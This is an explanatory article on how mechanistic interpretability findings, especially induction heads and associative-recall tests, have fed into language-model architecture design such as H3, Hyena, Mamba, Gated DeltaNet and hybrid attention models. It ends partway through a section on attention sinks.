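# Can interpretability improve AI capabilities as well as safety? Engineering uses of mechanistic understanding in architecture and training

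## What it means for interpretability to improve a model

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a trained neural network's internal parts and how they interact to produce its behaviour. Developers design how a network learns, but they do not write the procedures it learns, and nobody can fully explain the procedures inside the large language models behind today's chatbots. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people know about how they do it. Many researchers work on closing this gap for safety reasons, since examining a model's internals might reveal a dangerous tendency that tests of its outputs miss.

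The same knowledge might also help people build better models. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by nearly thirty researchers, concludes that mechanistic understanding could lead to more efficient architectures and better training procedures. The routes it lists include skipping computations that do not affect the output, choosing training data by its effect on the model, and building components whose learned structure people already understand. It adds that the field will probably advance fastest if it pursues scientific and engineering goals together. But it concedes that developers still generally train, evaluate and debug modern systems with techniques that do not rely on understanding their internals. The review was forecasting these benefits, so they have to be checked case by case.

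### How a transformer computes

The transformer is the architecture behind most current language models and the main subject of mechanistic interpretability. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and from then on keeps one running vector per token, which researchers call the residual stream. Each layer has two parts, an attention block and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Each part takes the stream as its input, computes a new vector and adds it to the stream. If one leaves out some rescaling steps, the stream after L layers is

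h(L) = h(0) + Attn(1) + MLP(1) + … + Attn(L) + MLP(L),

where h(0) is the token's starting vector. Because the stream is a plain sum, researchers can ask how much any one part contributed to the output.

Attention moves information between tokens. The MLP handles one token at a time and, as Barez and colleagues note, often retrieves facts. An attention block contains several heads that run in parallel. Each head multiplies each token's stream by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token up to and including it, and divides each result by the square root of the number of entries in the query. The softmax function then turns these scores into attention weights by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total, so that the weights are positive and add up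 to one. The head sums the values using these weights, and a fourth matrix converts the sum into a vector the same size as the stream.

An invented two-layer model processes the text "Paris is in". In layer 1, a head at "in" gives most of its weight to the previous token, so the stream at "in" carries information about the phrase "is in". The layer's MLP then adds a direction there that amounts to "a location comes next". At "Paris", the MLP adds one direction for "place name" and another for "France". In layer 2, a head computes its query at "in" from the "location comes next" direction, and the query matches the key computed at "Paris" from "place name". If the scores are 4 for "Paris" and 1 each for "is" and "in", softmax turns them into weights of about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045. The value at "Paris" carries "France", so the head mostly adds "France" to the stream at "in". The second MLP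 strengthens country names a little. The model then compares the final stream at "in" with a vector for every token in its vocabulary, applies softmax again, and gives "France" a probability of, say, 0.7.

Training starts from numbers like that 0.7. If the next word in the training text is indeed "France", the loss at this position is −ln 0.7, or about 0.36; had the model given "France" only 0.1, the loss would be 2.3. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, write the training loss for a text of N tokens in the standard form,

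L = −(1/N) Σ log p(token i | all earlier tokens).

The gradient lists how fast this loss would change as each weight in the model increases. A training step changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Pretraining repeats this step over an enormous body of text. Post-training then adjusts the model with smaller sets of examples, or with rewards for good answers, until it follows instructions and behaves as its developers want.

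When the model produces a fourth and a fifth token, the keys and values at "Paris", "is" and "in" stay the same, because they depend only on those tokens and the ones before them. The software therefore stores them in memory, in what is called the key-value cache, instead of computing them again. The cache grows with the text. In a hypothetical model with 32 layers, where each token adds 4,096 numbers for keys and 4,096 for values per layer, at two bytes a number, each token takes up about half a megabyte. A text of 100,000 tokens would fill about 52 gigabytes.

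### Features, circuits, probes and sparse autoencoders

The invented model's direction for "France" is an example of a feature, which is a direction or pattern in a network's activations (the numbers it computes on a given input) that represents a recognisable property of the input or output. Individual neurons would be more convenient to study, but one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that models represent many more features than they have dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles. Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis for large language models, since neurons can also respond to unrelated things for other reasons.

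Researchers use sparse autoencoders to pull such mixtures apart. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network trained on the activations of a model that itself no longer changes. Its encoder turns an activation vector h into a much longer list z, and its decoder D tries to rebuild h from z. Training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

the error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the total size of the entries in z. The penalty pushes most entries to zero, so each activation comes out as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. People (or other models) then read the passages on which an entry is active and guess what it stands for. The dictionaries can be huge: Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, cite a report of 34 million interpretable features in one of Anthropic's Claude models. They also point to an awkward question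 that the method leaves open. The recovered features may be the ones the model computes with, or they may reflect the training text and the design of the autoencoder.

A probe is a simpler tool, a small classifier trained to distinguish activations from texts that have some property from activations from texts that lack it. If a probe succeeds, the information can be decoded from the activations, but as Madsen and colleagues point out, this does not show that the model uses it. To establish that, researchers have to alter the activations and see whether the output changes. The difference matters to engineers because a monitor only needs the information to be present, whereas editing a direction that plays no part in the computation has no effect.

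A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out one identifiable computation. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, traced one completely. Their team at OpenAI trained small models on Python code. One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron in the first MLP is active on any opening quote, and another is positive on a double quote and negative on a single one. About nine layers later, an attention head computes its key from the quote-detecting neuron and its value from the quote-type neuron. The query at the final token is always positive, so the head attends to the opening quote and copies the sign that marks its type to the final token. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. When the team froze every other node at its average activation, the model still did the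 task almost perfectly. When they separately deleted only the nodes in their circuits, performance on the tasks fell badly.

### Capability, efficiency and safety

A claim that a finding "improved" a model could refer to its capability, efficiency or safety. Capability is what a model can do, measured by its performance on tasks. Efficiency is how much compute, memory or data it needs to do it. Safety concerns the harm that a model causes or makes possible, and how well people can detect and prevent that harm. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 papers, similarly sorts applications of interpretability into alignment, capability and efficiency.

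The headings overlap, though, as hallucinations (fluent statements that are false) show. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) lists them among the failures that persist or even get worse as models grow. Suppose a model for lawyers answers 100 questions, gets 70 right and invents a court case in the other 30. Its developers find and repair a fault in how it recalls case names, and it now gets 85 right. The higher accuracy is a gain in capability, and it is also a gain in safety because fewer lawyers will file briefs that cite invented cases. If the firm used to run each question five times and compare the answers to catch inventions, and now needs only two runs, it has also cut its compute by 60 per cent.

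A different remedy could have made the model safer but less capable. If the developers had trained it to decline whenever it was unsure, it might have invented only 10 cases but also declined 10 questions that it used to get right. An efficiency gain can also become a capability gain, because a developer who saves half the compute can use it for a bigger model.

### What counts as an engineering use

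Orgad and colleagues call interpretability work actionable if it informs actions toward some goal outside interpretability, and they define actions as decisions "that would not have been taken otherwise". Their definition covers doctors who overrule a diagnosis and regulators who write a rule. An engineering use is narrower because it requires a change to a model's architecture, its training or how it is run, made because of a finding about the model's internals.

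The test excludes some impressive work. Gao and colleagues also studied how a model decides whether a list in Python code needs one closing bracket or two. They found that it averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. A long list should therefore dilute the signal and lead the model to close a nested list too early, and it did. Long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability. This is good evidence for the explanation, but the team used it to make models fail and did not repair one, so the finding is not yet an engineering use.

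It is hard to establish whether a decision would have been the same without the finding, since nobody can rerun the history of a design. Dates and the designers' stated reasons help, although an introduction written after the results came in is weak evidence of what prompted the work. The table therefore grades the credit due to the finding, from weakest to strongest, using invented examples.

| Grade of use | What the finding contributed | Invented example |
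|---|---|---|
| Explanation after the fact | An account of why an existing change works | A team adopts a new activation function because it lowers the loss; a year later, researchers discover that it reduces interference between features. |
| Inspiration | The idea for a change, which engineers then developed by ordinary trial and error | A paper on how models keep track of line length gives an engineer the idea for a new way to encode position. |
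| Diagnosis | The location or cause of a specific fault, which the change then addresses | Researchers trace wrong dates to a head that confuses day and month, and the team adds training examples that separate the two. |
| Working component | A part of the training process or the running system | A probe for invented citations runs alongside the model, and the software regenerates any answer that sets it off. |

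Explanation after the fact fails the test that Orgad and colleagues set, because the team in the example would have adopted its activation function anyway. It still belongs on the scale, at the lowest point. Readers can easily mistake a good explanation of a successful design for its cause, particularly once later papers cite the two together.

Claims in the upper grades are also stronger and easier to check. If a probe is a working component, one can switch it off and measure what changes. If a diagnosis is right, the repair should remove the fault and leave most other behaviour alone. Inspiration is harder to check, because the new position encoding may work for reasons unrelated to the paper behind it, and another engineer might have thought of it without reading any interpretability research. The grades do not rank uses by benefit, since an architecture that owes only its first idea to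 interpretability could save far more compute than a probe used in a single product.

### Learning from models, and building them to be readable

Sharkey and colleagues discuss "microscope AI", in which researchers train a network on a body of data and then interpret it to learn something about the world. In one of their examples, researchers extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, and taught them to top grandmasters, which did not improve AlphaZero's own play. In another, researchers used an image network to find previously unknown features of cell shape that help predict which proteins immune cells make. Microscope AI may be valuable, but it is not an engineering use because it gives knowledge to people rather than improving the network.

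Building models to be easier to interpret is closer to engineering, but developers accept a weaker or more expensive model in exchange for a readable one. The quotation-mark circuit came from such a model. After each training step, Gao and colleagues set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, until only about one weight in a thousand was left in their sparsest models. With so few connections, the network has little room to spread one concept over many neurons. Across 20 simple coding tasks, the circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in a dense model (one with nearly all its weights in use) with comparable pretraining loss. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) gives evidence that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time, which is not the case in dense models.

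Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable capability, both to train and to run. At a fixed model size, removing more weights makes the circuits simpler but the model less capable. Larger models ease this trade-off, but the team found it difficult to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. They see room for better optimisation and software, but think sparse models will probably never approach the efficiency of dense ones.

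Later designs have been much more efficient. Mack and colleagues leave the weights dense and instead pass the input of every MLP through a sparse list of features, whose directions the chip computes on the spot instead of loading them from memory. They estimate that training takes 8 to 14 times as much compute as for a dense model with 1.3 billion parameters. Their model needed 20 billion tokens of text to reach a loss that the dense one reached after 3 billion. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs report a smaller penalty for Steerling-8B, a model trained with a built-in module of named concepts. They found that the penalty was small and stayed constant over a thousandfold range of compute, and that the model's benchmark scores were within about 10 per cent of the average for similar-sized models that had 2 to 16 times as much training compute.

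These compute requirements are for different kinds of explanation, however, and Guide Labs was measuring its own product. The concept module in Steerling-8B sits between the last layer and the output. It lists the concepts that contributed to a word but does not trace how the earlier layers produced them. The circuits in the weight-sparse models are detailed down to single connections. So far, more detailed explanations have required more compute.

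An expensive readable model could still be worth building if what researchers learned from it also applied to ordinary models. Gao and colleagues hope to build a series of such models up to the capability of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, so that researchers know which circuits to look for in frontier systems. Their bracket experiment gives some limited evidence that this can work, since the weakness they found in a sparse model also appeared in dense ones.

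## Induction heads and the design of alternatives to attention

An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed it. Researchers at Anthropic first described such heads in small transformers. People designing substitutes for attention that need less compute then used the copying task to test what their substitutes could not do. Several of them stated the test's origin, so readers can trace a finding about a model's internals to its use in designing an architecture.

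### Two heads that complete a pattern

The circuit consists of two heads in different layers. Suppose a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and has now reached the word "Mrs" again. If "Mrs" and "Dursley" are single tokens, A and B, the text has the form A B … A, and the circuit predicts that B comes next.

1. In an earlier layer, a "previous-token head" at B attends to the token just before it and copies information about A into B's residual stream. The stream at B now carries both its own identity and that of its predecessor.
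2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second A computes a query that amounts to "a token that came after A". The key at B matches it, because the head computes that key from the information copied in step 1.
3. The induction head therefore gives most of its attention to B. The value at B carries B's identity, and adding it to the stream at the second A makes B more likely as the next token.

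An ordinary one-layer model cannot do this. Its key at B depends only on B, so a query at the second A cannot locate B by the A that precedes it.

The rule works for any A and B, even if they never occurred together in the training data. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, therefore define the heads by their behaviour on a sequence of random tokens shown to the model twice. During the repeat, an induction head must attend to the token that came next the first time and raise its probability. The tokens are random so that the model cannot rely on a memorised phrase.

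### The evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning

In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier parts of a text to predict later parts. Olsson and colleagues measure it by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token than at the 50th. They followed 34 transformers through training and found that this difference jumped early, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, from below 0.15 to about 0.4, where it stayed. (A loss lower by 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct token about one and a half times as much probability.) Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models never formed them, and their in-context learning hardly developed.

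After the jump, models were much better at finishing the name "Dursleys" in the opening of *Harry Potter*, where it occurs several times. They were worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". One would expect both changes from a model that has started to copy earlier text.

Timing is weak evidence of cause, however. Perhaps models at this stage learn to combine layers in general, and induction heads are only one of several abilities that result. The team therefore changed the architecture. They let each key mix in the key of the previous token:

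k_j ← σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_(j−1),

where α is a number that each head learns and σ squeezes it to between 0 and 1. With this "smeared key", the key at B already contains some of A's key. A single head can then find B from the second A without a previous-token head. If induction is what matters, one-layer models should now acquire in-context learning, and deeper models might acquire it sooner. Both things happened.

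The team also deleted attention heads from trained models, one at a time, and measured the effect. In small models without MLPs, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. For small models with MLPs, Olsson and colleagues describe the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as causal but of medium strength. For large models, the evidence is only correlational because they had no deletion experiments at full scale. They note that the smeared-key test identifies a minimal mechanism for strong in-context learning, and that large models may also use others.

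The minimal mechanism is the useful part for someone designing a new architecture. A layer has what induction requires if it can associate each token with its predecessor and look tokens up by their content, even if it doesn't use attention.

### Why attention is expensive and what a fixed state saves

A head that processes N tokens computes about N²/2 attention scores. A text of 1,000 tokens therefore requires about 500,000 scores, and a text of 100,000 tokens requires about 5 billion. The key-value cache also grows in proportion to the length of the text. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) argue that attention is both effective and inefficient because it does not compress the text at all.

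A fixed-state layer does compress it. The simplest version is linear attention, which keeps one matrix S for each head and updates it at every token:

S_t = S_(t−1) + v_t k_tᵀ.

Here k_t and v_t are the key and value of the current token, and v_t k_tᵀ is the matrix of all products of their entries. To read the memory, the layer multiplies it by a query:

o_t = S_t q_t = Σ v_i (k_i · q_t), summed over all tokens i up to t.

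The output is a sum of values, each weighted by how well its key matches the query, as in attention but without the softmax. If keys and values have 64 numbers each, S has 4,096 entries regardless of the text's length. An attention head of the same size would store 12.8 million numbers for a text of 100,000 tokens, about 3,000 times as many.

The saving has a drawback, which follows from the formula. If all keys have length one and are mutually orthogonal, meaning that the dot product of any two is zero, then reading with the query k_j returns exactly v_j, because every other term in the sum vanishes. But a 64-dimensional space has room for at most 64 mutually orthogonal directions, so a 65th key must overlap with at least one of the first 64.

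Suppose it overlaps equally with all of them. Each dot product is then 1/8, because the squares of the 64 overlaps must add up to one. Reading with the new key returns

v_65 + ⅛ (v_1 + v_2 + … + v_64).

If the old values are orthogonal and have length one, the second term (the interference) is exactly as long as the first (the stored value). Reading with any old key now also returns an eighth of the new value. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, call such overlaps "memory collisions" and note that they become inevitable once the text has more tokens than the keys have dimensions.

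A model can tolerate some interference, so 64 limits only exact recall. Softmax attention avoids the problem by storing each pair separately. It also exponentiates the scores, so weak matches count for very little.

### H3, a layer built to pass the tests

State-space models are another family of fixed-state layers. They update a state vector x with x_i = A x_(i−1) + B u_i, where u_i is the current input, and read it out with a third matrix. By 2022 these models did very well on audio and time series but lagged behind transformers on language. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) investigated why. They started with two artificial tasks, citing Olsson and colleagues for the argument that variants of these tasks account for most of a transformer's in-context learning.

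In the induction task, a special marker appears somewhere in a string of 30 random letters and again at the end, and the model must output the letter that followed it the first time. In the associative recall task, the model must remember several pairs. Given "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", for example, it must answer "2". Two existing state-space models, S4D and Gated State Spaces, did badly on the induction task and imperfectly on associative recall. The team concluded that these models lacked the ability to remember a token that comes after a particular event and to compare tokens across the sequence.

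The H3 layer supplies both. It computes signals Q, K and V from its input, like attention, and combines them as

Q ⊙ SSM_diag( SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V ),

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The inner state-space model, SSM_shift, moves its contents along by one place at every token, so it holds the last few inputs. In the example, when the layer reaches "2", the shifted K still carries "a". The first multiplication lets the "2" through because an "a" came just before it. SSM_diag then holds the "2" for the rest of the sequence. At the final "a", multiplication by Q compares the current token with the stored key and releases the "2".

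The shift does the job of the previous-token head. In plain linear attention, the layer stores each token's key with that same token's value, so a single layer would link "2" with "2" and could not retrieve what followed "a". Shifting the keys forward by one token links "a" with "2", as the smeared key does.

The table gives the accuracy of two-layer models on the two tasks, and the perplexity of 12-layer models with about 125 million parameters on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing evenly among 20 tokens.

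| Model | Induction (%) | Associative recall (%) | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 | – |
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 |

H3 cut the perplexity gap to the transformer from 3.4 points to 0.4, which is good evidence that the missing abilities mattered for real text. However, the tests do not predict perplexity precisely: S4D beat Gated State Spaces on both tasks but had worse perplexity.

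The team also built a hybrid that kept two ordinary attention layers and used H3 for the rest. Its perplexity was 19.6, one point better than the transformer's. But a hybrid of Gated State Spaces and two attention layers reached 19.8, even though Gated State Spaces alone had failed the induction task. Once a model had two attention layers, the design of the other layers made much less difference.

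The hybrids also performed well at larger sizes. On the Pile, a large, varied text dataset, a 2.7-billion-parameter hybrid had a perplexity of 5.4, compared with 5.7 for GPT-Neo, a transformer of the same size. A 1.3-billion-parameter hybrid generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a comparable transformer. Fu and colleagues also wrote faster software for training state-space models. They call this software critical for reaching billions of parameters, but it did not draw on the work on induction heads.

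Interpretability contributed more than loose inspiration to H3. The induction-head circuit led to a test that exposed a specific weakness in older models, and the new layer removed that weakness. This comes close to a diagnosis, but the team found the weakness by scoring the older models' outputs and did not need to trace any circuit inside them. H3 later came up in a forum dispute over whether interpretability research speeds up progress in AI capabilities.

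### What Hyena and Mamba took from the same tasks

Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) write in *Hyena Hierarchy* that they relied on reasoning tasks "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability", including recall and induction. They used these tasks to identify properties of attention that a replacement should keep: its operation depends on the input, it can connect tokens at any distance, and it doesn't need more parameters to handle longer texts.

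Hyena generalises H3. It alternates between multiplying by a signal computed from the input and applying a long convolution, which is a weighted sum over all earlier tokens with weights that depend only on how far back each token is. H3 is the special case with two such rounds. Hyena's designers made the recall tasks harder by enlarging the vocabulary and lengthening the text. On texts of hundreds of thousands of tokens, Hyena was over 50 percentage points more accurate than the alternatives based on state spaces and ordinary convolutions. On the Pile, a Hyena model with 335 million parameters matched a transformer's perplexity with 20 per cent less computation. The Hyena paper also reports that the layer ran twice as fast as highly optimised attention on 8,000 tokens and 100 times as fast on 64,000.

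Mamba came out at the end of 2023. Gu and Dao (Dao had also co-led the work on H3) motivate it with two tasks, induction and "selective copying", in which a model must reproduce certain tokens scattered irregularly among irrelevant ones. Earlier state-space models apply the same update at every token, so they can copy something from exactly ten places back but cannot store one token and ignore the next based on what the tokens are. Mamba therefore computes parts of the update from the current input, including the matrix that writes to the state and the one that reads from it. This prevents the usual fast training by convolution, so Gu and Dao devised another algorithm that keeps the large intermediate state in the chip's fastest memory.

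Gu and Dao report that Mamba solves both tasks, even on sequences of over a million tokens. They also report that it generates text five times as fast as transformers of similar size, and that a version with 3 billion parameters matches transformers twice as large.

Perfect scores on these tasks turned out to be a poor predictor of recall from real documents. Yang and colleagues later trained Mamba and a transformer under identical conditions, each with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. Mamba averaged slightly higher than the transformer on common-sense questions (53.1 per cent against 52.3), but lower on tasks that require finding information in a given text (21.0 per cent against 37.0).

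### How much of the gap is recall

Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, had already traced the problem in other attention-free models. They trained 17 language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, some with attention and some with gated convolutions, a class in which they include H3, Hyena and the recurrent network RWKV. The best of the attention-free designs trailed attention by up to 2.1 points of perplexity on the Pile. To locate the difference, they sorted the test tokens into two groups. One contained tokens that complete a pair of words seen earlier in the same text, but only if the pair was rare in the training data, so the model was unlikely to have memorised it. The other contained all remaining tokens.

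The first group, the recall tokens, made up only 6.4 per cent of tokens but accounted for 82 per cent of the average gap. Among the models with roughly 160 million parameters, Hyena had an overall perplexity of 11.60, against 11.01 for attention. On the recall tokens, Hyena's perplexity was 5.00 and attention's was 2.16. On all other tokens, Hyena was slightly better, at 12.28 against 12.45. Hyena's loss on the recall tokens was 0.84 higher than attention's. Because these tokens were 6.4 per cent of the total, this added about 0.05 to Hyena's average loss, which accounts for the whole overall difference. Even a Hyena model with 1.4 billion parameters was worse at recall than a transformer with 70 million.

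Identifying recall by repeated word pairs is crude because it misses cases where the text returns to an idea in different words, and it may count some tokens that a model could have predicted without recall. The 82 per cent figure is also an average over different designs. For a model with long convolutions and no gating, recall explained only about 40 per cent of the gap.

The result was surprising because H3 and Hyena had passed earlier recall tests. Arora and colleagues say those tests were too easy, with only one query per sequence, always at the end, and a vocabulary of fewer than 50 tokens. Real text requires several recalls at different places, from a vocabulary of many thousands. In their harder test, multi-query associative recall, a model reads a list such as "A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2" and must then give the values of A, C, F, E and B in one pass. Attention solved it with vectors of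 64 numbers at every length they tried, from 64 to 512 tokens. The two-layer gated convolutions needed vectors with at least as many numbers as the text had tokens to get above 90 per cent accuracy.

The difference arises because a convolution's weights are fixed once training ends, so a filter that carries information forward ten places does so in every text. A convolutional layer therefore needs three filters to look up A, C and F at three different distances. Attention instead uses the content of each text to determine how far back to look.

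This explanation suggested a repair, which the team tested by adding three attention layers to BaseConv, its own minimal gated convolution. The layers applied attention only at selected tokens. At about 360 million parameters, BaseConv had a perplexity of 11.01 without attention. Adding attention at tokens that had already occurred in the text lowered this to 9.54, close to the transformer's 9.44, and closed 85 per cent of the gap with the transformer on recall tokens. Adding it at random tokens instead raised perplexity to 12.94. The improvement therefore came from placing attention where recall was needed. When the three layers applied attention at every token, perplexity fell to 8.59, and the model needed 18 per cent fewer operations than the transformer.

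Of all the work on these layers, the study by Arora and colleagues most convincingly links a specific deficit to an architectural change, and it also depends least on looking inside a network. They found the deficit by sorting predictions and explained it with mathematics about what convolutions can compute. Associative recall is much older than interpretability research on transformers, and they trace it to work on memory from 1969. Olsson and colleagues added a reason to think this skill was central to language models.

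### Whether small tests predict large models

If short artificial tasks could reliably predict which architecture will do best at scale, designers could reject most ideas after a few minutes of training. *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* (Poli, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea with a set of six tasks called Mechanistic Architecture Design. Three of them test recall, in a plain version, a version with irrelevant tokens in between, and a version in which keys and values are several tokens long. Two others test selective copying and memorising a fixed list of facts. The sixth, compression, comes directly from interpretability research, which had found that early layers often gather information from several tokens onto one so that later MLPs can decode it. The task requires a model to compress a sequence into a single token and then reconstruct the sequence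 from that token.

The team scored 21 architectures as tiny two-block models. To make the comparison fair, they gave all the fixed-state designs the same total memory and tried several training settings for each. They then trained more than 500 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters on the Pile.

Hybrids, which mix different kinds of layer, were on average 8.1 per cent more accurate on the small tasks, and mixing also helped at scale. The best mixture for a given amount of training compute had attention in about a quarter of the layers, or about 10 per cent when memory use was also taken into account. The new designs had up to 20 per cent lower perplexity than the strongest existing ones for the same compute.

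Scores on the small tasks tracked perplexity at scale when the team compared successive versions of Hyena, and when they compared Mamba with a hybrid version of itself. The relationship was noisier across different families of architecture. The Hyena comparison was not fully independent, because the team had used the same tasks to help design those versions. Memorisation scores showed no association with performance at scale, perhaps because all the designs did about equally well on that task. When the team trained models on single bytes instead of word pieces, the ranking changed considerably, and some designs without attention beat the transformer.

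The tests therefore seem adequate for choosing among variants of one design but weak for choosing between families of designs. Poli and colleagues warn that two-block models cannot represent more complicated arrangements of layers. The tests can still be valuable as a cheap filter when each full-scale training run costs millions of dollars.

### The delta rule

Another response to the recall problem was to improve how a fixed-size state stores information. Plain linear attention only adds to its state. If a text says that a meeting is on Tuesday and later moves it to Thursday, the memory under the key "meeting" becomes the sum of both days. Mamba2 multiplies the whole state by a number α_t between 0 and 1 before each addition. This makes old entries fade, but it cannot erase Tuesday without also weakening everything else in the state.

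The delta rule corrects one entry at a time. The layer first reads out what it has stored under the current key, S_(t−1) k_t. It then removes some of that and writes the new value in its place:

S_t = S_(t−1) (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ.

Here I is the identity matrix, and β_t, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the layer overwrites. If the key has length one and β_t is 1, reading with k_t afterwards gives exactly v_t, so the memory returns "Thursday" alone. Anything stored under an orthogonal key stays the same. The rule can also be derived as a single step of gradient descent on the error ½‖S k_t − v_t‖², with β_t as the step size, so the layer is in effect training a small memory while it reads.

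The rule has the opposite weakness to Mamba2's. It changes one association per token and so cannot quickly clear the memory when the text moves to a new subject. Gated DeltaNet, the layer that Yang and colleagues designed, does both:

S_t = α_t S_(t−1) (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ.

When α_t is near zero the layer wipes its state, and when it is near one the layer applies the plain delta rule.

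Tests in which a model must find one item hidden in a long text support this account. In a repetitive text of 8,000 tokens, with little else worth storing, the plain delta rule found the item 98.8 per cent of the time, the gated version 91.8 per cent and Mamba2 only 30.4 per cent, because the item had faded from its memory. In real essays of 4,000 tokens, where a layer must discard a lot, the gated version found the item 92.2 per cent of the time, Mamba2 56.2 per cent and the plain rule only 18.6 per cent.

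None of this removes the limit of 64 orthogonal keys. Even Gated DeltaNet retrieved a long random identifier from 4,000 tokens of text in only 27.6 per cent of cases. On recall from real documents it averaged 30.6 per cent, slightly above Mamba2's 29.8 but well below the transformer's 37.0.

Hybrid models did better than either. Yang and colleagues combined their layer with attention limited to a window of 2,000 tokens, and the model averaged 39.0 per cent. Adding Mamba2 layers raised the average to 40.1. But they had cut the test documents to 2,000 tokens, so the window covered the entire input. The results show that the two kinds of layer work well together, but they don't measure recall from beyond the window.

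### Short convolutions

Gated DeltaNet has another component that resembles the smeared key. Before it uses its queries, keys and values, it passes each of them through a short convolution, a learned weighted sum over the current token and the few before it. With a span of four tokens, the new key would be

w_0 k_t + w_1 k_(t−1) + w_2 k_(t−2) + w_3 k_(t−3).

If only the first two weights are nonzero and they add up to one, this is the formula Olsson and colleagues used in their architectural test. H3's shift layer, which Gu and Dao describe as a standard local convolution, is also related.

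Zeyuan Allen-Zhu's Canon layers, introduced in 2025, turn this ingredient into a general-purpose component. A Canon layer adds to each token's vector a weighted sum of the vectors of the last few tokens. It can be placed at several points in a block, and it works in transformers, linear attention and state-space models. Allen-Zhu developed it by pretraining models on artificial tasks that isolate individual skills, such as how many reasoning steps a model can carry out without writing them down. His method resembles Mechanistic Architecture Design, and it again relies on behaviour more than on circuits.

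The induction circuit offers a good explanation of why such a small addition as a local convolution helps. Without the convolution, a model has to use an attention head in an early layer to fetch the previous token. But for most designs that include one, this explanation came after the fact. Local convolutions were standard long before anyone had found an induction head, and Yang and colleagues list the convolution in describing their block without tracing it to induction heads.

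### Use in large models

Hybrids have moved from research models into large ones. Yang and colleagues note that MiniMax-01, a large model from the Chinese company MiniMax, interleaves linear and ordinary attention. Alibaba adopted Gated DeltaNet for Qwen3-Next in September 2025. Three of every four layers use it, and the fourth uses full attention with a gate on its output. Alibaba kept the combination for Qwen3.5, released in February 2026. Kimi Linear, which Moonshot AI published in October 2025, has the same three-to-one ratio. Its fixed-state layers refine the gated delta rule by letting different parts of the state fade at different rates.

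If only one layer in four keeps a growing cache, the cache takes up three-quarters less memory. The hypothetical 32-layer model that needed 52 gigabytes for a text of 100,000 tokens would need about 13, plus a small constant amount for the fixed states. Moonshot reports a reduction of up to 75 per cent for Kimi Linear, and up to six times faster generation with a million tokens of context. These are the developer's own measurements at the most favourable length, and the advantage is much smaller on short texts.

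Poli and colleagues had also found a quarter to be the best proportion for training compute. They were mixing attention with Hyena, though, and agreement on such a round number may be partly luck.

By this stage, designers draw on interpretability mostly indirectly. Yang and colleagues trace the delta rule to a learning rule from 1960 and forgetting gates to recurrent networks from 2000. They cite work on recall by Arora and colleagues, among others, for the weakness they wanted to fix. Moonshot's team tested its layer on multi-query associative recall. The induction circuit now influences these models chiefly through a benchmark, which engineers made harder in 2023 after weak designs had passed the original version.

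## Attention sinks and the redesign of the attention layer

The hybrid models of 2025 and 2026 still contain ordinary attention layers, and designers have been changing those too. Several of the changes concern the attention sink, a token that receives much of the attention even though its content is irrelevant. In language models, it is usually the first token of the text. Researchers found sinks by examining where attention goes inside trained models, and engineers soon used the finding to run existing models efficiently on very long texts. The finding's role in the design of the newer attention layers is harder to establish.

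### Why unused attention needs a destination

At a token that has not occurred before, an induction head has nothing to copy, but softmax still makes its weights add up to one. Suppose the head can see four tokens and none of them matches, so that all four scores are 0. Each token then gets a weight of

exp(0) / (4 × exp(0)) = 0.25,

and the head adds the average of four irrelevant values to the stream. Lower scores don't help. If all four were −10, the weights would still be 0.25, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

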